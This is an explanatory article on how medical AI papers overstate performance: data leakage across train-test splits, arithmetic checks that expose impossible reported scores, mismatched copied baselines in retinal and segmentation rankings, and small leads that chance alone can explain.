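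A separate validation set doesn't fully solve the problem if researchers can choose it after seeing the results. Del Pup and colleagues calculated that picking the most favourable validation person for each test person could bring DeepConvNet's median back up to 100% for Parkinson's and 99% for Alzheimer's. They recommend averaging over many choices of validation set. They did not run significance tests on their comparisons because the training sets of different folds overlap, which would make the usual tests exaggerate the certainty.

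### How many papers are affected

Brookshire and colleagues looked at 63 papers that used deep learning to detect brain disorders from EEG. Only 17 clearly kept each person's data on one side of the train-test split. Another 39 split by segment, three did both in different analyses, and four were unclear. Some of the 39 may have done nothing wrong, because Brookshire and colleagues assumed a split by segment whenever a paper mentioned segments but not people, and they also counted studies that deliberately trained a separate model for each patient. Their search was not exhaustive.

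Racz and Csukly checked 95 schizophrenia papers for splitting by segment and for selecting features before the split. They found at least one of these mistakes in 61 papers, about 65%. The systematic review *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy* found that only eight studies, or 22%, had at least one analysis free of leakage. Feature selection caused leakage in all 15 studies that used it.

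The schizophrenia papers also allow a rough estimate of how much leakage has raised published scores. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% for analyses with leakage and 86% for those without. These analyses differ in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. But six of the papers included results both with and without leakage, and their average accuracy also fell by 11 points, from 99% to 88%, when no person's data was in both the training and test sets. The drops in Racz and Csukly's own tests were mostly larger, possibly because researchers are less likely to publish a leak-free result that is close to chance.

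Researchers who worked on brain scans already knew about these problems. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019), Wen and colleagues listed MRI studies with clear or possible leakage, along with their reported accuracies. Several reported at least 98% accuracy in distinguishing Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. One of these reported 99% and already had 107 citations, though Wen and colleagues could not determine whether it had leakage. Two other studies on the list reported only 85%, so a modest score does not rule out leakage.

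### Larger Alzheimer's studies report lower accuracy

Varoquaux and Cheplygina combined 478 studies of Alzheimer's diagnosis from six earlier reviews and found that studies with more people tended to report lower accuracy, even though more training data should make a model better. The pattern was particularly concerning for predicting whether somebody with mild memory problems will develop Alzheimer's disease, the question that matters most to doctors.

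Leakage could produce this pattern. Brookshire and colleagues note that when a model identifies people instead of the disease, the bias may be stronger in a small study. Tuning by hand also raises the score more on a small test set, because a few lucky cases have a larger effect.

Luck and selective publication could make small studies report higher scores than large ones even without leakage. If a method's true accuracy is 75%, a test on 40 people will typically miss it by about seven points in either direction, while a test on 1,000 people will miss it by little more than one. If researchers mostly publish their better results, small studies will report many scores above 80% and large ones hardly any.

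The patients may also differ. A small study often recruits at one hospital with one scanner, while a large cohort may combine many hospitals and include people whose symptoms are harder to classify. The lower accuracy in large studies would then accurately measure performance on a harder and more realistic task. Varoquaux and Cheplygina at least partly favour this explanation, since they describe the larger studies as closer to real-life conditions. They also found that later studies did better than earlier ones on large samples, so the field has made some progress.

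The meta-analysis compares different studies of different people, so these explanations are hard to separate. A cleaner experiment would run the same leak-free analysis on random subsets of different sizes from one large cohort. If accuracy rose with the number of people, the downward trend in the literature would have to come from differences between the studies, such as leakage, selective publication or their choice of patients. For now, the trend is a reason to discount high scores from small studies, but it doesn't show how much leakage contributes to them.

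### Searching for a possible confusion matrix

Finding leakage usually means reading the methods closely or rebuilding the model. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes a consistency check that needs only the published scores and a description of the test. It works because the counts in a confusion matrix must be whole numbers.

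Suppose a paper reports a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.90 for a model tested on 10 people with a disease and 20 without it. A sensitivity of 0.80 means that the model correctly identified exactly 8 of the 10 people with the disease, since 7 would give 0.70 and 9 would give 0.90. A specificity of 0.90 means that it correctly identified exactly 18 of the 20 people without the disease, since 17 would give 0.85 and 19 would give 0.95. The model was therefore right about 26 of the 30 people, which gives an accuracy of 0.87. An accuracy of 0.90 would need 27 correct answers, so no set of predictions on these 30 people could have produced all three scores.

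The general test works the same way for *p* positive and *n* negative cases. It looks for whole numbers of correctly classified positives, from 0 to *p*, and negatives, from 0 to *n*, that together reproduce every reported score after rounding. A reported 0.945 stands for anything from 0.9445 to 0.9455, or a slightly wider range if the score might have been truncated instead of rounded. If no pair of numbers fits, either the scores or the assumptions about the evaluation are wrong.

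The example has only 11 × 21 = 231 pairs, and a computer can try them all. For larger datasets, Fazekas and Kovács go through the possible values of one number in the pair and calculate which values of the other fit each score. This makes the search fast enough for millions of cases.

They released the method as free software, described in *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023). The software also covers tasks with more than two classes and predictions of continuous quantities, and it has ready-made settings for ten public medical datasets. In one of their examples, a model gets 81 of 100 positive cases and 850 of 1,000 negative cases right, so its accuracy is 0.8464. If a paper reported 0.8474 instead, the software would flag it. With 1,100 cases, each extra correct answer raises accuracy by about 0.0009, so most four-decimal values between 0 and 1 are impossible.

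### Why averaging over folds makes the search harder

Papers that use cross-validation often calculate each score separately in every fold and report the averages. This can make an otherwise impossible set of scores possible. Take the same 10 ill and 20 healthy people, and divide them into five folds of six:

| Fold | Ill people found | Healthy people cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
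|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1 | 5 of 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | | | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The model found 9 of the 10 ill people, but its average sensitivity across folds is 0.80 because the one it missed was the only ill person in their fold. All three scores are now correct, although a single test of 30 people could not have produced them.

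The test therefore has to consider the results in each fold. Even five folds with ten positives and ten negatives each allow about ten billion combinations. Instead of trying them one by one, Fazekas and Kovács use integer programming, a technique for finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of conditions. Their method works only for scores that rise in equal steps with each correct answer within a fold, which are accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy, so it cannot handle an F1 score averaged over folds.

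Papers often don't report how many positive and negative cases each fold contained. The test must then check every possible division, and it shows the scores to be impossible only if no division could produce them. If the paper also doesn't state whether the scores were averaged over folds or calculated from pooled predictions, they must be impossible under both methods.

### The preterm-birth papers

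The best example comes from research on preterm birth. An electrohysterogram records the electrical activity of the uterus, and researchers hope to use it to predict preterm birth. A public dataset contains 38 recordings from preterm pregnancies and 262 from term pregnancies. Many papers reported nearly perfect predictions on this dataset.

In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) reimplemented the methods of 11 papers and could not reproduce their high scores with a correct procedure. They concluded that the original researchers had most likely oversampled the data, creating artificial preterm cases, before splitting it. They demonstrated the resulting bias on two artificial datasets.

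Fazekas and Kovács later asked whether arithmetic alone could have exposed the problem. They took one of the 11 papers, which reported a sensitivity of 0.9139, a specificity of 0.9733 and an accuracy of 0.9447 from five-fold cross-validation. Oversampling had raised the number of preterm cases from 38 to 244, but the paper didn't make clear whether the artificial cases were used only for training. There are 918 ways to divide the 38 preterm and 262 term recordings into five folds that meet the test's basic requirements, and none of them could produce the three scores. When Fazekas and Kovács assumed 244 preterm cases instead, the software found a division that could.

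One fold in that division has one preterm case and 101 term cases, and another has 100 preterm cases and one term case. A random shuffle would almost never produce this. The software stops at the first solution it finds, so the division proves that the scores are possible with 244 preterm cases, but not that they are likely.

A simpler calculation also supports this explanation. Accuracy in a single test is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the numbers of positive and negative cases. The reported sensitivity and specificity imply an accuracy of about 0.966 for 38 preterm and 262 term recordings, well above the published 0.9447. For 244 preterm and 262 term recordings, they imply exactly 0.9447. Averaging over folds can shift these figures a little, which is why the full search was necessary, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

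The arithmetic shows that the published scores could not have come from ordinary five-fold testing on the 300 real recordings. It doesn't show when the authors created the artificial cases or how much these raised the score; that evidence comes from the reimplementation by Vandewiele and colleagues. The two studies are not fully independent, because Kovács was an author of both, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the published numbers.

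### What the consistency test cannot detect

A set of scores can pass the arithmetic test and still be badly inflated. Shuffling one person's segments across the split changes which cases are in the test set, but the model still gets a whole number of them right. The 99.8% accuracy that Brookshire and colleagues deliberately produced is arithmetically possible, as are scores inflated by early feature selection or by tuning on the test data. Scores calculated from an invented confusion matrix would also pass. The preterm-birth mistake was detectable because it changed the number of test cases.

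The test is weaker when papers report few scores, round them heavily or use large test sets. The Alzheimer's dataset that Del Pup and colleagues used has 17,252 windows, so every accuracy with two decimal places is possible, and only a mismatch between several scores could reveal an error. The test does not cover ROC-AUC, because it cannot be calculated from one confusion matrix. It also does not cover Dice scores averaged over patients, which segmentation papers commonly report. The 2023 version of the software also did not support repeated random splits, which are common in medicine.

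A failed test doesn't identify the cause of the mismatch. Fazekas and Kovács describe their results as certain, but that is true only if they assume the right number of cases and the right procedure. The cause may be a typing error or an unusual definition of sensitivity, like the one they found in an influential paper on skin lesions. It may also be a disagreement about what to count. For example, some researchers score every pixel of a retinal photograph, while others score only those inside the circular field of view.

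## Copied numbers and tables that compare unlike measurements

Authors can measure their own method without leakage and still mislead readers by comparing its score with scores copied from other papers. The comparison is fair only if both groups measured the same thing. Two researchers checked a hundred papers on outlining blood vessels in photographs of the retina and found that the groups had often measured different things.

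### Why authors copy scores

*Automatic Segmentation and Measurement of Vasculature in Retinal Fundus Images* compares a new vessel-outlining method with several popular ones. The competitors' scores come from the website of DRIVE, a public set of 40 retinal photographs. The new method has higher accuracy and specificity than the others and slightly lower sensitivity than some of them. Whether that makes it better depends on how the other groups calculated their scores.

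Copying published scores saves a lot of work. Fischer, Kiechle and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Growing of Patch Size*, tested a new way of training segmentation networks on 15 datasets with five-fold cross-validation. They trained the standard baseline themselves, which took 75 runs, and each further competitor would have taken another 75.

Code may also be missing or incomplete. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Selection of Retinal Vessel Segmentation Pipelines*, ran five vessel-outlining methods on the same images instead of comparing published scores. They could retrain only three, because the other two had no reproducible training procedure. For those two, they used the trained models that the original groups had released. The five models had therefore not all learned from the same photographs, and Yan and colleagues warn against crediting the differences between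 their results to network design alone.

Copying a rival method's published score can also be fairer than re-running the method carelessly, because the copied score may be harder to beat. Researchers who re-run a rival's method may set it up badly, and they have little reason to look for the mistake if their own method wins. The rival's developers had every reason to get the best results from it. GAVE, one of the five retinal methods, was extremely sensitive to the cut-off above which a pixel counts as a vessel. Yan and colleagues used the cut-offs in the code its developers released, but a less careful group could easily have picked a worse one.

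A copied score is comparable with a new one only if both groups used the same test cases and expert labels, counted the same pixels, and averaged in the same way. Readers can rarely check this. The averaging method affects some scores but not others. In a five-fold example from Fazekas and Kovács, sensitivity is 0.739 whether one averages the folds' scores or pools the predictions first. But precision, the share of flagged cases that really are positive, is 0.761 with the first method and 0.747 with the second. Authors often don't state which method they used, and there is no consensus on which is better.

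### Two ways to count the pixels of a retina

DRIVE scores copied from different papers may not be comparable, even though the dataset has fixed sets of 20 training and 20 test images and uses one annotator's outlines as the reference. Methods label each pixel as vessel or not vessel, and most groups report accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. Each photograph is a bright disc that fills 69% of a black rectangle, and the black border contains practically no vessels. Some groups count only the pixels inside the disc, while others count all the pixels in the rectangle.

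Suppose a method labels 94% of the pixels inside the disc correctly. It will almost certainly label the border correctly too, because the border is black. Its accuracy over the whole rectangle is then 0.69 × 0.94 + 0.31 × 1, or 0.959. The score is almost two points higher for exactly the same outlines, while many authors in this field report improvements of a tenth of a point.

Counting the border around the disc lowers any method's error rate by 31%, so the accuracy of the worst methods rises most. A method with an accuracy of 0.93 inside the disc rises to 0.952 when the border is counted, and would appear to beat one that scored 0.95 without it. On the first test image, a program that drew no vessels would score 0.87 inside the disc and 0.91 over the whole rectangle.

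*A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2021) examines how often researchers mixed scores measured inside the disc with scores measured over the whole rectangle. DRIVE also contains a second person's outlines of the vessels in the test images, which many papers use as a human baseline. That person's accuracy is 0.9473 inside the disc and 0.9636 over the whole rectangle. Sensitivity hardly changes, because it depends only on vessel pixels.

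The human baseline and the method can also be scored over different areas. According to the data that Kovács and Fazekas collected, Sreejini and Govindan reported in 2015 an accuracy of 0.9633 for their method and 0.9470 for the human, an apparent lead of 1.6 percentage points for the method. But the method's scores are possible only if they were computed over the whole rectangle, while 0.9470 is close to the human's accuracy inside the disc. Over the whole rectangle, the human scores 0.9636, slightly higher than the method.

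### What the hundred papers had measured

Kovács and Fazekas gathered 90 papers by searching three publication databases and following references from the most cited results, then added ten recent ones, mostly on deep learning. The collection therefore represents influential work rather than a random sample. All the papers reported the three usual scores to at least three decimal places.

They then applied an early version of the arithmetic consistency test, first assuming that a group had counted only the pixels inside the disc and then that it had counted the whole image. This works because the border adds more than 100,000 vessel-free pixels to an image, which changes the accuracy implied by a given sensitivity and specificity. For the first test image, the second annotator has a sensitivity of 0.7965 and a specificity of 0.9722 inside the disc. These imply an accuracy of 0.9492 if only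 the disc counts, but 0.9565 if the whole image does.

The scores in 36 papers were consistent with measurement inside the disc, and those in 28 with measurement over the whole rectangle. The scores in the remaining 36 were consistent with neither. One of these papers reported the highest accuracy in the collection, 0.9898, but its sensitivity and specificity imply an accuracy of only about 0.97 inside the disc and 0.98 over the rectangle.

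A score that fits neither assumption may be only slightly wrong. If a group drew its own disc and made it just 1% larger than the official one, scores with four decimals would fail the test on more than half of the images. Some groups probably did this, since a number of papers give the human's accuracy as 0.9464 or 0.9470 instead of 0.9473. But the count of 36 may also be too low, because most papers report only averages over the 20 images, which are harder to rule out. Among the 36 papers that also gave scores for individual images, 20 fitted neither assumption, and 15 of those 20 would have passed on their averages alone.

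A ranking is invalid if it includes at least two methods measured on different regions. Kovács and Fazekas found such rankings in 91 of the 100 papers. They also list ten review articles that merely repeated published scores, so readers who consulted a review for a neutral comparison would have found the same mix of measurements.

Reading the papers more closely would not have solved the problem, because only 29 of the 100 stated which pixels their authors had counted, and the scores matched the statement in only 15 of those.

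### The corrected ranking

To produce a fairer ranking, Kovács and Fazekas dropped the 36 papers that fitted neither assumption and converted the 28 whole-rectangle accuracies into disc accuracies. The conversion essentially reverses the 0.94 example. It assumes that a method marks almost none of the black border as vessel. They estimated its error at 0.001 on average and 0.003 at worst. They also tested it on an earlier method from Kovács's group, for which they knew both accuracies. The conversion gave a disc accuracy of 0.9500, and the true value was 0.9494.

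The new ranking of the 64 remaining methods was only weakly correlated with the old one, at 0.18, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For example, two methods from 2016 had nearly equal published accuracies, 0.9527 for Li and colleagues' and 0.9522 for Singh and Srivastava's, but the first was calculated on the disc and the second on the whole rectangle. After correction, the accuracy of Singh and Srivastava's method fell to 0.9311, and it ranked 58th, while Li and colleagues' ranked ninth.

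A neural network from 2020 that was 30th in the old ranking leads the new one with an accuracy of 0.9582. Two networks with a published accuracy of 0.9706 come next with 0.9578 each. The gap of 0.0004 is smaller than the conversion error, so the three are effectively tied.

The correction also shows that the field progressed more slowly than the published scores suggested. By those scores, a program beat the human annotator by a point in 2007, and later programs reached accuracies of 0.98 to 0.99. After correction, programs first matched the annotator in 2014, and the best was still only one point ahead when Kovács and Fazekas wrote.

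After correction, the methods that had counted the whole rectangle were clearly worse on average than those that had counted only the disc. Kovács and Fazekas suggest that counting the border made weak methods look competitive and so brought them attention. This is plausible, but deep learning may also explain part of the difference. Deep learning methods did better in general, and they make up 12 of the 36 disc methods in their list but only four of the 28 whole-rectangle ones. Either explanation could hold even if nobody chose to count the border in order to get a higher score.

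The corrected ranking fixes only one mismatch. It still includes two networks that their authors had tuned on the test images, including the one by Li and colleagues. Researchers could also have avoided the score that needed correcting by reporting the Dice score, as Kovács and Fazekas recommend. The Dice score ignores correctly labelled background, so a black border adds nothing to it.

Re-running every method on the same pixels avoids the conversion, but it doesn't necessarily produce one ranking. Yan and colleagues tested their five methods on 244 images from six datasets, leaving out DRIVE because one of the released models had been trained on it. FSG-Net had the best average F1 score, 0.77, while SA-UNetv2 found the largest share of vessel pixels, 85%. Scores often differed more between datasets than between the leading methods, so a table for one dataset may not predict which method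 will do best on another, even if all its scores were measured the same way.

### Skin lesion scores that other papers repeated

Copying also spreads numbers that were never comparable with those in other papers. Fazekas and Kovács took the ten most cited papers from a survey of skin lesion classification, which means recognising melanoma and other growths in photographs. Seven gave enough detail for the consistency test. Two of these passed completely. In three others, between one in 18 and one in nine of the sets of scores were impossible, which may be due to typing errors.

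The other two had larger problems. In a 2018 paper by Harangi, with 312 citations, all 20 sets of scores were impossible for the test images described. Fazekas and Kovács tried several innocent explanations, such as swapped columns or a comparison with only one of the two other kinds of lesion, but none could account for the scores. They did not find out what had gone wrong, and concluded that nobody could compare these scores with other results on the same dataset.

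In the second paper, by Al-masni and colleagues (2020), half of the eight sets failed because the authors had calculated sensitivity twice, once with each class as the positive one, and averaged the results weighted by class size. For the tumour model with 40 ill and 160 healthy test patients, averaging 80% and 90% in this way would give 88%, which is the model's accuracy. If a table listed that 88% as sensitivity beside the ordinary 80% of an identical model, the first model would appear eight points better.

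Al-masni and colleagues had described their weighting, so a careful reader of their paper could have noticed it, but not someone who read only a later paper that copied the number alone. Fazekas and Kovács write that other researchers often repeat such scores for ranking, although they cite only one example. We also can't tell from ten famous papers how common the problem is across the field.

### One method, several published scores

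The score copied for a method depends on which paper it comes from, even when the papers measure the same thing. Fischer and colleagues collected published Dice scores for nnU-Net, a self-configuring segmentation program that many papers use as a baseline. All the scores came from five-fold cross-validation on public datasets. The table below gives the lowest and highest scores, in percent, for five of these datasets. These ranges include Fischer and colleagues' own runs of the standard program.

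| Task | Scores found | Lowest | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung tumours | 4 | 68.33 | 72.11 | 3.78 |
| Colon tumours | 4 | 45.04 | 48.41 | 3.37 |
| Abdominal organs (BTCV) | 6 | 82.79 | 83.56 | 0.77 |
| Brain tumours | 4 | 73.98 | 74.12 | 0.14 |
| Abdominal organs (AMOS22) | 4 | 88.58 | 88.64 | 0.06 |

Which number an author copies matters a great deal for lung tumours but hardly at all for AMOS22. On lung tumours, a new method with a Dice score of 71 would score almost three points above the lowest published nnU-Net result and one point below the highest, and the author could cite a real paper for either comparison.

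Fischer and colleagues train a network on small pieces of a scan first and larger ones later. Their method scored 72.77 on lung tumours, 2.77 points higher than the 70.00 they got from their own run of nnU-Net. The gain is only 0.66 points over the 72.11 reported in the original nnU-Net paper, and 4.44 points over the lowest published score. Their own run is the best comparison because only the training procedure differs, but a reader who saw only that result might not realise that nnU-Net had once scored higher.

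Most of the scores come from the group that develops nnU-Net, so inexperienced users can't fully explain the spread. The group itself reported 72.11 for lung tumours in the original paper and 69.83 in the program's later online documentation, though it says the two versions of the software perform equally well. Fischer and colleagues cite randomness in training and possible differences in how the data were prepared, but don't say how much each contributes.

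Combining scores from different papers can reverse a ranking found within one paper. In their paper calling for better baselines, Isensee and colleagues reported 83.08 for the standard nnU-Net on BTCV and between 83.28 and 83.35 for three larger versions. In another paper, the same group reported 83.56 for the standard version. A table that took the larger versions' scores from the first paper and the standard version's score from the second would rank the standard version first.

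The lung tumour scores also support the case for copying. The original authors' 72.11 is higher than all three later runs, so copying it would have set the hardest test for a new method. The most informative table would therefore show both the copied score and the new paper's own re-run, with each labelled. If they agree, the baseline is probably sound. If the re-run is three points lower, readers know that the new method's advantage may depend on the setup.

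### Websites built from copied numbers

The tables on Papers with Code are designed to hold numbers copied from papers. Since the site's relaunch, AI has extracted these numbers, which makes the tables much easier to keep up to date. Automated extraction should also reduce the temptation to list only competitors that make a method look good, since the site can include every paper it finds.

An AI system that reads a paper can confirm that a number appears in it, that the number belongs to the named method and dataset, and that it is a Dice score rather than an accuracy. It can also distinguish scores the authors measured from scores they copied. Without this distinction, one number repeated in five papers could look like five separate measurements.

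Extraction can't recover information that is missing from a paper. In the retinal papers, even a perfect reader would have found an explicit and correct statement of which pixels were counted in only 15 of 100 cases. In another 14, the reader would have recorded a statement inconsistent with the scores. If a paper doesn't describe how the data were split, extraction can't show whether any patients were in both the training and test sets. It also can't show whether the authors' code would produce the printed number.

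Arithmetic checks on the scores could recover some of the missing information. The free consistency software by Kovács and Fazekas has settings for seven public retinal datasets and two skin lesion datasets. A website could run it on every set of scores it extracts, put disc and whole-rectangle results in separate tables, and flag scores that are consistent with neither.

A website also has to decide which scores to show when papers report different results for the same method. If it keeps only the best score, nnU-Net gets 72.11 for lung tumours, and methods that many groups have tried have more chances of a lucky high score. If it shows all four scores, readers can see that a one-point lead on this dataset means little. Fischer and colleagues assembled that comparison by hand and don't regard it as complete. A site that extracts every reported score could produce such comparisons automatically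 for every popular baseline.

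## Whether small improvements are more than chance

A results table can put the wrong method first even if it has no leakage and no copied numbers. If the tumour model beats a rival by one point on 200 patients, the order might reverse if the developers tested on 200 other patients or trained both models again. A typical published improvement is about one point, so whether it reflects a better method depends on how much scores vary between patient samples and between training runs.

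### Which patients are in the test set

The tumour model classified 176 of its 200 test patients correctly, or 88%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 83% to 92%. If researchers repeated the test on many samples of patients and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. The interval for sensitivity is wider, from about 65% to 90%, because sensitivity depends on only the 40 patients with a tumour.

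The bootstrap is one way to get a confidence interval. A computer draws 200 patients at random from the 200 in the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of interval on 12 outlining and 12 classification tasks, with 19 models for each kind of task. This simple version of the bootstrap was the most dependable across settings, and it usually took seconds. They also note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals from companies seeking approval for AI devices.

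The number of patients a test needs depends on the score. André and colleagues found that a confidence interval 0.05 wide typically requires about 250 cases for an average Dice score but about 1,000 for balanced accuracy. An outlined scan gives more information than a classified image because its Dice score summarises thousands of pixels, while a classification is only right or wrong.

Confidence intervals are too narrow if researchers treat many images of one patient as independent cases. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined models that analyse videos of operations. One test set had 2,231 frames from ten videos. Accounting for which frames came from the same video made the interval for the Dice score 2.3 times as wide. In another dataset, the interval for one measure of how well models recognise surgical actions became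 13 times as wide.

### Training the same method again

A neural network starts from random values and sees its training cases in random order, often with random alterations. Two training runs on identical data therefore produce different models. Bosma and colleagues measured this effect by retraining five published algorithms seven to ten times each, changing only these random choices. The last column gives the gap between the best and worst run in percentage points.

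| Task | Test cases | Runs | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing prostate cancer (MRI) | 300 | 7 | ROC-AUC | 2.3 |
| Diagnosing pancreatic cancer (CT) | 361 | 7 | ROC-AUC | 3.8 |
| Judging whether lung nodules are malignant (CT) | 602 | 10 | ROC-AUC | 1.7 |
| Outlining the prostate (MRI) | 139 | 7 | Dice | 1.9 |
| Outlining the pancreas (CT) | 361 | 7 | Dice | 0.2 |

In four of the five tasks, an unchanged method could have scored more than a point higher by chance. Each algorithm was an ensemble of at least five networks, which averages out some of the random variation. Single networks varied more. For pancreatic cancer, the standard deviation between runs was 0.022 for single networks and 0.012 for the ensembles. The consistency of the pancreas outlines is weaker evidence than it seems, because the expert outlines in that test set were poor.

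The usual significance test can give a significant result even when two models differ only by chance. In this test, the paired bootstrap, researchers redraw the test patients many times and count how often one model beats the other. Bosma and colleagues applied it to pairs of runs of the same method. With a 5% threshold, it should have raised a false alarm in 5% of these comparisons, but it did so in 26 of 174, or 15%. The 15% is a rough figure because the 174 comparisons reuse only 24 trained systems.

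The paired bootstrap tests whether one trained model is better than another. Most papers claim that a new *method* is better, and one run of each method is weak evidence for that, because two runs of the same method can produce models of unequal quality.

Bosma and colleagues recommend a permutation test for comparing methods over repeated runs. The test repeatedly shuffles which scores belong to which method and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. In their simulations, it gave false positives 4.7% of the time, almost exactly the intended rate. The drawback is the computing time needed for repeated runs. Training one ensemble of five networks took about 180 hours on a graphics processor, so ten runs of each of two methods would take about 3,600 hours.

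Random variation between training runs could also change who wins a challenge. Bosma and colleagues simulated PI-CAI, a challenge on prostate cancer in MRI, assuming that every team's method varies between runs as much as Bosma and colleagues' own method. If all the teams retrained, the winner would have only a 38% chance of winning again.

### What the results tables leave out

Few papers report enough for readers to judge either kind of luck. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference. Of these, 83.3% claimed to outperform the best existing methods, but 54.8% reported no measure of variability and only one paper gave confidence intervals.

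Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues then reconstructed the missing intervals. Calculating an interval for an average Dice score requires the number of test scans and the standard deviation, which measures how much the score varies from scan to scan. Papers often omit the standard deviation, but it can usually be estimated from the average, since a method that averages 0.95 can't have scored low on many scans. To estimate it, they fitted a curve to the results of 19 methods in an earlier challenge and checked it against 56 others. The reconstructed widths were typically within about 0.002 of the real ones.

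The reconstruction was possible for 77 papers. The median interval was 0.03 wide, three times the median gap of 0.01 between the first- and second-ranked methods. In 50 of the 77 papers, the second-ranked method's average was inside the first-ranked method's interval.

The 50 leads may still be real. If one method scores 0.01 higher than another on every scan, it is clearly better, however wide its confidence interval. Much of that width comes from some patients being harder than others, which affects both methods because they are tested on the same patients. Telling whether a lead is real therefore requires both methods' scores on each case, which results tables almost never include.

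### Estimating the chance that the leader is no better

In their 2025 study *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou and colleagues examined this problem in 347 papers from the same conference. They searched titles and abstracts for "classification" and "segmentation" and kept the papers that had either as their main task, 126 on classification and 221 on segmentation. Two researchers independently recorded each paper's claims, how it split the data, its scores and any measure of uncertainty. Two others settled disagreements.

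More than 80% of the papers claimed that their method outperformed the others. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers ran a significance test. The median lead over the second-best method was 0.01, in accuracy for classification and in Dice score for segmentation. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

For each paper with enough information, the researchers estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was actually at least as good as the first, which they called the probability of a false claim. This probability can't exceed 0.5, because the first method scored higher.

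The estimate depends on how closely the two methods' results agree case by case, which is called model congruence. For classification, this is the share of cases that both methods get right. For segmentation, it is the correlation between the two methods' Dice scores on the same scans. Higher congruence makes a lead more convincing because less of the lead can come from patients who happened to suit one method.

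Suppose two classifiers have accuracies of 0.84 and 0.83 on the same 500 images, and both are right on 75% of them. Then only the leader is right on another 9% (45 images), and only the runner-up on another 8% (40 images). The other images don't show which model is better, because both models were right or both were wrong. The evidence for the leader is therefore that it was right in 45 of the 85 cases where exactly one model was right. A fair coin tossed 85 times would land heads at least 45 times with a probability of about one third.

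The Bayesian calculation makes this exact. Call the true share of cases that only the leader gets right *p*₁, and the share that only the runner-up gets right *p*₂. The leader is truly better if *p*₁ is larger than *p*₂. Before seeing any results, the calculation treats every possible division of cases between "both right", "only the leader", "only the runner-up" and "both wrong" as equally likely. After *n* test images, of which *x*₁ went to the leader alone and *x*₂ to the runner-up alone, the plausible values follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares that add up to one:

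(*p*₁, *p*₂, rest) ~ Dirichlet(*x*₁ + 1, *x*₂ + 1, *n* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ + 2)

In the example, the distribution of the shares is Dirichlet(46, 41, 417). A computer draws many sets of shares from it and counts how often *p*₁ is no larger than *p*₂, which gives a probability of about 0.29. With 4,000 images and the same percentages, the leader wins 360 cases to 320 and the probability falls to about 0.06. It drops below 0.05 at roughly 4,600 images.

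The example assumes that the images come from different patients, who are a random sample of the patients of interest. It also treats the two trained models as fixed, so training luck plays no part. And it assumes that both models are right on 75% of the images. The same accuracies permit anything from 67% to 83%, and the answer changes a great deal:

| Both models right | Probability with 500 images | Probability with 4,000 images |
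|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 75% | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 82% | 0.11 | below 0.001 |
| 83% | 0.02 | below 0.001 |

In the last row, the leader gets right every image that the runner-up does, plus five more of the 500. A one-point lead can therefore be solid evidence that the leader is better, but checking this requires the case-by-case results.

For segmentation, Christodoulou and colleagues divide the lead by its standard error, as in an ordinary paired t-test:

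*P* = *t*ₙ₋₁( (*m*_B − *m*_A) / √((*s*_A² + *s*_B² − 2*r* *s*_A *s*_B) / *n*) )

Here *m*_A and *m*_B are the average Dice scores of the leader and the runner-up, *s*_A and *s*_B their standard deviations, *r* the correlation between their scores and *n* the number of scans. The function *t*ₙ₋₁ converts the result into a probability. If the leader is ahead by 0.01, both standard deviations are 0.2 and the correlation is 0.67, the probability is about 0.31 on 62 scans and 0.06 on 620.

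### The results for 174 papers

Only 43 of the classification papers and 131 of the segmentation papers gave enough information for the calculation, which required a separate test set of known size and an accuracy or average Dice score for at least two methods.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the calculation | 43 | 131 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% | 53% |
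| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% | 25% |
| Test set needed to support a lead of 0.01 | at least 8 times the median | 10 times the median |

Classification did worse despite its larger test sets, because each classified image provides so little information. The 86% comes from about 37 of 43 papers. As an estimate for the wider field, it has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 93%.

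### How far the calculation can be trusted

Christodoulou and colleagues did not have the case-by-case results of the papers they judged, so they took congruence values from other results. For classification, they ran five network designs on 12 imaging tasks. For segmentation, they used the 19 methods from the earlier challenge. The median congruence was 0.67 for both. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the calculation with the lower and upper quartiles (0.47 and 0.83 for classification, 0.44 and 0.82 for segmentation) and when they varied the reconstructed standard deviations.

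This check is weaker for very accurate classifiers. Two models with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.93 must both be right on at least 88% of the images, so none of the three borrowed values is possible. Christodoulou and colleagues then used the nearest possible value, here 88%, which assumes that the two models never fail on the same image. Real models often do, since some images are hard for every model. On 500 images, their assumption gives a probability of 0.10. If the models fail together on 4% of the images, the probability is 0.01, and the paper would move from the doubtful group to the sound one.

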